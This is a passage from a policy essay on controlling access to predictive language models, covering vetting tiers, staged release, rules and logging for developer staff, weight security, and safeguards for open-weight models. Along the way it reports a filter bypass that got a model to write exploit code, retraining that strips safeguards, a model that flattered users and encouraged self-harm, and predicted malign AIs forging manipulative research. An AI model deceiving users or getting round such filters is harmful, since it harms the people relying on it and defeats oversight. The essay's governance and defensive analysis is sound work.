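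The provider could also check the draft answer for signs of an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues list open questions about when models predict AIs, including what changes the probability a model gives to the sentence "this was written by an AI". A provider could add that sentence to a base model's draft and withhold the draft if the probability is too high. But this would block a lot of harmless text, such as the bland article that GPT-3.5 attributed to an AI writer. It also wouldn't show whether the predicted AI is malign. The check is useless with an assistant, because the author is openly an AI.

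None of the filter tests described here measured whether a filter catches questions like this one. Their harmful requests were about harmful subjects, such as weapons or dangerous medical advice. Researchers could test whether a filter can distinguish between paired questions that differ only in their time horizon or in how improbable their premises are. They could also count how many ordinary questions about pensions, climate and family history the filter blocks. These tests are feasible now, but they would measure only whether the filter follows its rule. To find out whether the blocked answers were dangerous, researchers would first need a way to recognize a manipulative message from a predicted AI.

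## Who should have access, and what rules should bind the developer's own staff?

Nobody has yet shown that filters can catch questions like the retirement one, so a provider also has to decide who may ask them. It can offer the public a restricted model and keep a less restricted one for people it has vetted. It also has to decide what its own employees may ask, since they may have access to versions of the model that customers don't.

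### A keycard for a model

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, treats a trained model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the file. It needs use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, and controls that stop users from getting around those limits, for example by retraining a copy of the model.

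Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model can't allow some uses while preventing others, because people then know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce any text. Users couldn't generate text unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, and those who found one could use the model without restriction.

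A provider that hosts the model can make finer distinctions. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A provider can also limit how many questions each person asks, which makes distillation harder and reduces the total risk from repeated questions.

Shevlane also describes an application that inserts each question into a fixed template of sample questions and answers, so the model answers only questions about mathematics. A template for a predictive model could name a trusted research group and next month's date, and let the user fill in only the topic. People who had never heard of careful conditioning would get some of its benefit, although they could still choose a topic that made the document improbable.

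### Tiers and vetting in 2026

The leading developers now use tiers mainly for cybersecurity and biology. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had filters that sent some requests about hacking and biology to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar arrangement for a later model. Organizations must pass a verification program for security or life sciences, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

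OpenAI's security program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. OpenAI later added tiers for people who could show they worked in cyber defense (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The highest tier gives access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and can help analyze software without its source code. Customers who don't let OpenAI retain their data may face limits on such models, because OpenAI can't easily see how they use them. For biology, OpenAI asks organizations to describe themselves and their proposed uses (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

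Vetting makes it harder for a malicious user to get the less restricted model, or to return under another name after losing access, but it does much less to prevent careless use. A hospital's head of security could pass every check and then ask the model for a letter from a future great-grandchild. To reduce that risk, a provider would have to test whether applicants know how to question a predictive model, for example by showing them ten questions and asking which ones depend on a distant date or an improbable premise.

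Legitimate users bear much of the burden of these restrictions. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company expected the filters to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists were affected more than most users. Forkast reported that an update cut the rerouting of harmless biology questions by about 85%, but that questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the broad filter on the grounds that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

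Researchers without a qualifying employer may be unable to avoid the filters. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some researchers. In other work, the filters can make little difference. On one test of scientific research tasks, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

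Vetting also gives the developer influence over its customers' industries. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. OpenAI wants to avoid arbitrary choices by using objective criteria and automating the checks over time. That should help individuals with ordinary identity documents more than it helps small foreign firms whose work is hard to verify.

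### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also begin with a few users and add more as it learns. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders, started in April 2026 with about 50 partners and added about 150 organizations in June. Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release when it announced the larger group in *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

Starting with a small group of users limits the damage while the developer learns. At the rates in the earlier illustration, 50 organizations asking 1,000 questions each would get about one bad answer on average, while a million questions from the public would produce about 20. If someone recognizes the first bad answer, the developer can fix the cause before the wider release.

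If nobody recognizes misuse during the first stage of a release, the developer may conclude that the model is safe. Staged release therefore works better against hacking, which victims usually discover eventually, than against a forged research report that its readers believe is sound. It also gives the first users an advantage and makes other defenders wait for tools that could protect them.

### What the US government did

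On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for advanced models. A developer could ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide based on classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer would choose together. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

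Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

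The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bove reports that the administration feared hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its filters, and the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

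Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop also reported that older models already had these abilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

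It is fairly well established that the Amazon report prompted the order, but much less clear why officials thought the report justified withdrawing the models when older ones could match them on this task. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order "standardless" and its technical basis contested. The reasons for lifting the controls are better documented. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, in its letter, cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

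OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent the government customers' names and received feedback. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders.

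The evidence about the government's reasons is mostly second-hand. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that two White House offices had raised concerns and that officials wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats first. According to *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, an unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. In OpenAI's own tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

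The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the export order made later "voluntary" requests hard to refuse. It also worries that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the government still hadn't published it, and that even which models it covered was unclear. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so these aren't two independent assessments.)

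All the reported concerns were about hacking, not about what a model might predict, but the episode confirms that a provider can withdraw a hosted model almost immediately. But a rule about foreigners shut out everyone because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign. A provider that wanted only trained users to ask about the 2050s would have the same problem unless it kept a record of who had been trained.

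### Rules for the people who built the model

The export order restricted some of Anthropic's staff by nationality, not by what they asked, so it wouldn't have stopped an American engineer from asking for their own obituary. Hubinger and colleagues say that a leading developer needs enough internal coordination to avoid careless use at every point, but they don't set out detailed rules. The following rules would be workable.

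By default, employees would use the same filtered assistant as the public. Anyone who wanted a base model or an unfiltered version would need permission for each project, and that permission would end with the project. Programs would need permission too, because an agent running in a loop can send more questions overnight than a person sends in a year.

Before each question, the employee would write down which document they want, who would probably have written it, its date, and what the team will do with the answer. An entry might read, "A technical note from this group, due next month, to help us choose between two experiments." This takes a minute. The engineer who wants an obituary would have to give "curiosity" as the purpose, and might well decide not to ask. One statement could cover all the questions from a program that uses a fixed template it can't change.

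A second person would have to approve any question that reaches more than, say, a month ahead, or whose premise has a natural probability below 1 in 100. In the earlier example, a premise with that probability carried a forgery risk of about 1%. The reviewer would judge the accumulated details together and write down an opinion before reading the employee's argument, which makes the reviewer less likely to repeat the employee's mistake.

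Employees shouldn't be able to choose who reviews their questions to the model, or try another reviewer after a refusal. Assuming everyone's errors are independent, the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse gives an 82% chance that, if ten employees each consider a harmful question, at least one wrongly thinks it worth asking. If each must persuade a different colleague, the chance that the question goes ahead drops to 22.5%. If all ten must go to the same reviewer, it drops to 13%, because that one person would also have to be wrong. If two fixed reviewers must both agree, it is about 2%.

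The review work need not be overwhelming. If 200 employees each ask 20 questions a day and 2% of the questions need review, there would be 80 reviews a day. At ten minutes each, they would take a little over 13 hours, or roughly a day's work for two people. Reviewers would need to answer within hours, because a team only a few months ahead of its rivals can't wait weeks for permission.

The developer would also log every question, including those from its directors, in a record that the people asking can't alter. Someone who doesn't report to the directors should be able to inspect it. Thirty days is too short a time to keep the log, because a forged research plan might do no visible harm until a team has spent a year building from it. The developer should store the answers separately, because an auditor can usually tell from the question alone whether someone broke the rules, without reading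 an answer that might be manipulative.

Finally, software would screen each answer before anyone reads it. Filters can't reliably detect a skilled forgery, so for the riskiest questions the developer could also have someone with no authority over the project read the answer and pass on only a short summary. That person could still be misled, but a malign author would find it harder to get detailed instructions to the people able to carry them out. The summary would also leave out details that make a genuine report useful, which is a good reason not to require this step for ordinary questions.

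### What developers already require

Some of these rules resemble what developers already require of their customers.

| Rule for staff | Closest published practice for customers |
|---|---|
| Separate permission for unrestricted models | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organizations; OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber only in its highest tier |
| A written purpose for each question | OpenAI asks organizations about their proposed uses when they apply for biology access |
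| A second reviewer for long-range or improbable questions | For some higher-risk GPT-5.6 conversations, OpenAI has a larger model review the context |
| A lasting log of every question | Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default |
| Screening before anyone reads the answer | OpenAI withholds GPT-5.6 output that its review finds unacceptable |

The customer rules are looser in some ways. For example, an organization describes its purpose once and can then ask anything the filters allow. The filters screen for hacking and weapons, so a question about a share price in 2056 would not trigger a review.

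The published commitments have much less to do with staff. After the export order, Anthropic promised the government early access for testing, prompt reports of serious misuse, joint research and work on a common industry standard. None of these promises limits what its employees may ask a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for what a model can do, such as the "Critical" level for hacking. These thresholds can determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but staff can still ask careless questions of a model that falls below them.

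The executive order has a similar gap. Its 30-day period comes before a release to trusted partners, so it might never apply to a model that the developer keeps for its own staff. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has called voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reports and more outside visibility into how companies use their models internally. Arnold was responding to failures to contain AI agents, but the same visibility would help outsiders check whether a developer follows its own rules on questions.

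### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies the weights can use the model without following any of these rules. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider information security necessary even if every group that develops predictive models uses them responsibly. Governments and terrorist groups would have strong reasons to steal such a model.

Employees can be a route for theft, so permission to query a model shouldn't include permission to copy its files. The developer can also slow copying by limiting how fast data leaves the system that stores the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The model's answers are small enough to pass through this limit easily.

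Encryption can also make a stolen model less useful to a thief who lacks the key. Shevlane describes methods of training a model so that it works well only with a secret key, which the developer can keep on secure hardware. Researchers designed these methods mainly for models that run on customers' machines, which Shevlane considers very hard to control. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers has an easier task, though it still has to protect both the key and the weights.

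The US government has also used export policy to control who can hold model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes an export rule, then due for replacement, that covered the weights of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The rule banned their export to some countries. Elsewhere, only companies from a favored group of countries could store them, in data centers that met strict standards for computer, physical and staff security. Open-weight models were exempt because their weights are already public.

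### How much to keep secret

Hubinger and colleagues also recommend some secrecy about what predictive models can do, so that rivals don't learn what is possible. Companies that sell models have a strong reason to publicize their models' abilities instead. In the same post that announced limited access to GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the model's results on hacking tests and compared them with a rival model's. The advice is more realistic for a model that stays inside the company. If a developer found that its base model could predict the main results of next year's research papers, the developer could keep that secret without losing sales.

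But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a mistake. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* looks at how Anthropic judged that model's chemical and biological risks. The company disclosed no independent assessment of these risks, although its own judgment relied largely on subjective evidence. It did give outside reviewers a nearly final version of the model for some other risks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects more broadly that treating access as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say or public debate.

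Secrecy about predictive models could also endanger other developers. If one developer finds a forged solution to alignment in its model's output, the others need a warning, but the warning reveals that the model is good enough to forge one. A confidential channel would let the developer warn them while revealing less. The June executive order created a similar clearinghouse for software flaws, through which companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find flaws and distribute fixes. A comparable body could collect reports of manipulative outputs and pass on the type of question that produced them, without naming the developer.

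Independent testing doesn't require full disclosure. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send the developer a tool for examining the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers could have deeper access if they agreed not to share details that would help someone rebuild the model. The developer could publish its rules for staff and how often people break them, give its capability results only to the inspectors, and keep its training methods to itself. The public would still need to know who the inspectors are and who chose them.

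## What can be done once others have equally capable models?

A developer can log its employees' questions and vet its customers, but a rival with an equally good model doesn't have to do either. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that access controls stop working once capable models are widely available, because others can steal a model, copy it or build one with the same abilities.

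*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which it hosts, after outside testers found that the model flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way because it published the weights, which people download more than three million times a month.

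### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but any user can switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious users are a concern. A published filter could still help against careless questions. For example, someone curious about their retirement has little reason to disable a filter that asks for a nearer date.

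Malicious users will disable a safeguard that is separate from the model's weights, so developers also try to build safeguards into the weights. One approach is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or to suppress what it has learned. Casper and colleagues report that in tests by independent teams, retraining on harmful examples defeats even the best of these defenses within several hundred steps (a step is one round of small changes to the weights).

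Nobody can stop people from retraining weights they have downloaded. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the underlying problem, since researchers also removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could retrain. That is a good reason for providers to guard their retraining services, but they can also close those services, which makes the risk from hosted models easier to contain.

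A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents containing terms associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the total, from a large collection of web text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added later, and the filtering did not visibly reduce unrelated abilities.

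The team also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of dangerous material. The two defenses have different weaknesses.

| What the user does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model on relevant biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Retrains the model on unrelated text | Unaffected | Soon stops working |
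| Puts a text containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Retrains the model and supplies the text | Fails | Fails |

A model with both defenses also failed when the attacker combined retraining with a relevant text. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. Finding suitable text may be a bigger one. The team that built the biology collection used in the attack reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for data would slow an attacker.

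Removing individual words from training data can work better than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the word-filtered model with about 1/7,000 as much computing, and as well as the document-filtered model with about 1/30 as much. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because dangerous models will be much larger.

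When Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical text, restoring the knowledge took about 13 times as much text as it did for a model that had learned medicine and then had it suppressed. The figure of 7,000 therefore doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much effort.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists data filtering as one of five current safeguard practices, but the results of filtering vary. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of it was ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering is also harder to use against hacking than against biological misuse. Zhuo and colleagues argue that many attacks rely on general skill at reasoning and writing code, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for programmers.

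### Safeguards for people who mean no harm

The retirement question requires no dangerous knowledge, so filtering biology out of the training data would not help the person who asks it. A developer would have to change the model's predictions about who writes documents in 2056. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Predicting that an AI might write a page, perhaps deceptively, seems more like a general tendency, because a model can learn it from news, fiction and ordinary conversation.

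The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data greatly reduced misaligned choices. They also found that adding the stories only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. This lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. A developer could therefore treat an existing base model before publishing it, without retraining it from scratch. But Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the stories change the model's estimate of who wrote a page from the future.

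Careless users won't attack such a safeguard, but they may remove it by accident. A company might retrain an open-weight model on its own manuals and lose a protection it never knew about, just as retraining on unrelated text removed circuit breaking. Safeguards in the original training data are therefore more promising for careless users too. However, if the safeguard consists of missing knowledge, a user can restore that knowledge through the prompt, for example by pasting in ten articles about dangerous AI before asking about 2056.

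Leaving out text about AI also has a drawback, according to *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, because a less capable model may not produce safety research in time, or may produce bad research.

### The three risks of using a head start

The leader can also try to do something useful before its rivals catch up. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes three ways this could fail. The team could run out of time because someone else builds a dangerous AI first. It could ask for too much and receive an answer from a predicted manipulator. Or it could cause a disaster directly, for example by building a powerful AI that it wrongly believes to be safe. If *T*, *M* and *D* are the chances of these failures, and they are independent, then

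P(success) = (1 − T)(1 − M)(1 − D)

Asking for more lowers *T*, because a better answer saves more time, but raises *M*, because better answers are less probable. Since the factors multiply, reducing a large risk is worth a modest increase in a small one. If *T* is 90%, cutting it to 80% doubles the chance of success, while raising *M* from 1% to 6% reduces that chance by only about a twentieth.

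In the post's example, safety research will take an average of 35 years and dangerous AI will arrive in an average of 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. Suppose the team can save ten years at a time by asking the model for more. The table shows the chance that the research finishes first, and the largest risk of manipulation worth accepting to save each further ten years.

| Time saved | Chance that the research finishes first | Largest risk worth taking for the last ten years saved |
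|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | |
| 10 years | 50% | 84% |
| 20 years | 92% | 46% |
| 30 years | 99.8% | 8% |

Replacing every year with a month leaves the percentages unchanged and better fits a lead of two to seven months. The 84%, which looks reckless, follows from assuming that the team will almost certainly fail otherwise. A team that is too pessimistic about its chances could use the same calculation to justify asking a terrible question.

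It may seem odd to predict people carrying out a plan when the team could carry it out itself. The advantage is that conditioning on success discards the worlds where the plan failed. Let *c* be the plan's real chance of success, and *n* the model's probability, before conditioning, that the predicted world contains no malign AI. By the odds rule, the chance that the answer is genuine is

nc / (nc + 1 − n)

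If *c* is 10% and *n* is 99%, asking has about a 91% chance of working, compared with 10% for carrying out the plan. Asking is better whenever *n* is greater than 1 / (2 − *c*), which is about 53% in this example. This assumes that the team can succeed once it has a genuine answer, but the team may still have to build something before its rivals do.

Rivals can also lower *n* for everyone. Hubinger and colleagues warn that each strange action people take on a model's advice makes the world look slightly more as if a malign AI were steering it. Later models will learn from records of that world. A careful team that takes few strange actions might still find its questions more dangerous because other developers took many. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* ends with the related worry that someone else will almost certainly make a fatal mistake before careful users can apply any of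 its advice.

### What to spend the time on

Hubinger and colleagues first suggest safety research, which stays useful after the leader loses its lead. If the leader finds a better way to detect deception in a model, it can publish the method and its rivals can use it too. Any research the leader gets from its predictive model still has to be modest enough that people could have written it.

They also suggest using a model to predict what would happen if someone released a particular powerful AI. A prediction of a good outcome is worthless, because the AI could make the world look fine to every camera. They trust a prediction of disaster more, and think such a warning might persuade the AI's creators not to release it. The creators could check the warning with their own model. But both developers would be asking their models about a world that contains a powerful AI. Careful users try to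 avoid such questions, so the developers should accept only a yes or no answer.

A team could improve coordination by having the model predict how other developers would respond to different arguments for slowing down or joining forces. Predictions a few days ahead would be enough, which keeps the risk lower. However, a model might find a convincing argument for something false, and people in the persuasion experiments could barely detect falsehoods. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want the team to make sure a claim is true before using a model to promote it. A rival could use its own model to persuade the leader, with less concern for the truth.

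The remaining ideas are weaker. A team could forecast inventions in other industries and spend the profits on safety, or ask the model for a technology such as whole brain emulation. Hubinger and colleagues admit it is unclear how some of these technologies would reduce the danger.

Hubinger and colleagues would rather use each new model for safety research as it arrives than save the best one for a single decisive act. Weaker models arrive earlier, when malign AI is probably further away, and using them gives the team practice. This seems right when a lead lasts only months, because a team that waited would have to learn how to query its model while its rivals caught up. It conflicts somewhat with the warning about strange actions, which led them to favor a few actions with broad effects over many with narrow ones. Ordinary research papers should add little strangeness, so the conflict is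 mainly a reason to avoid using a model to guide frequent, unusual political or business decisions.

### Rules that apply to every developer

Once the lead is over, the former leader can influence how others question their models only through agreements and laws. Developers could agree on a maximum time span for questions, a minimum probability for premises, and a duty to log every question. If these rules applied to everyone, careful developers would not have to fear losing business to careless ones. The rules would be harder to enforce than limits on training, because a large training run requires a building full of chips, while an employee can ask a forbidden question in seconds. Inspectors would therefore need access to the logs.

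A standard for publishing weights would be easier to enforce, because a developer could run the required tests once before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful purposes before publishing it. They also want better ways to trace a model back to the one it was made from. This would help investigators identify altered copies that people pass on, but it wouldn't reveal what people ask them.

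Developers could also share reports of manipulative answers, so that they can all stop when any one of them catches a forgery. For this to work, the reports must include answers that someone caught before they did harm.

Existing laws cover only part of the problem. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties, which also cover open-weight models, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the market, so it may not cover a predictor that only a developer's own staff use.

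California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing misuse by staff. It requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, although members had proposed several. The framework in the June executive order is voluntary.

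Neither the EU's law nor California's limits what employees may ask a model, and a forged report that someone caught in time might not count as an incident under either. More efficient training could also weaken both laws. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year, which is below California's threshold, and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the EU's as well.

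### Preparing for wide access

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favor a broad set of defenses and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them. Resilience works no matter who holds the model or what they ask it.

Most of the detailed proposals concern malicious users. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers prevention, biological monitoring, tracing the source of an attack, and preparing medical and industrial responses. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* includes protective equipment, air cleaning for buildings, and help for organizations that can't afford good defenses against hacking. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that attack software in controlled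 settings, so that defenders find the weaknesses before attackers do.

Some older institutions would limit the harm from careless questions. Deposit insurance, for example, gives people less reason to join a bank run. Suppose that an alarming forecast would raise the chance of a run to 90% without insurance but only to 30% with it. With insurance, a forecast of 90% would no longer be self-fulfilling, even if every depositor's model made it. Independent testing offers similar protection against forged research. An inspector who tests a new battery before sale doesn't need to know whether its design came from a human, a model or a malign AI that the model predicted.

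The main objection is that these preparations may come too late. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and government institutes already treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) notes that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and argues for building several layers of defense before anyone shows that such viruses work as weapons. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it is adding safeguards, which could make an early failure worse.

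Kapoor and colleagues reply in part that they expect slow changes in people and organizations to limit how fast AI transforms society, which would leave more time to prepare. But hospitals, regulators and power companies also change slowly, while a small group that wants to release a virus has much less to reorganize.

Resilience also depends on society surviving the first failure well enough to respond. That is likely after a bank run or a hacked hospital, and plausible after many disease outbreaks. It is much less likely if a developer follows a forged solution to alignment and builds a malign AI that it can't stop. Protective equipment and insurance wouldn't help then. The developer would have to reject the design before building it, or a law would have to require someone else to check it first.
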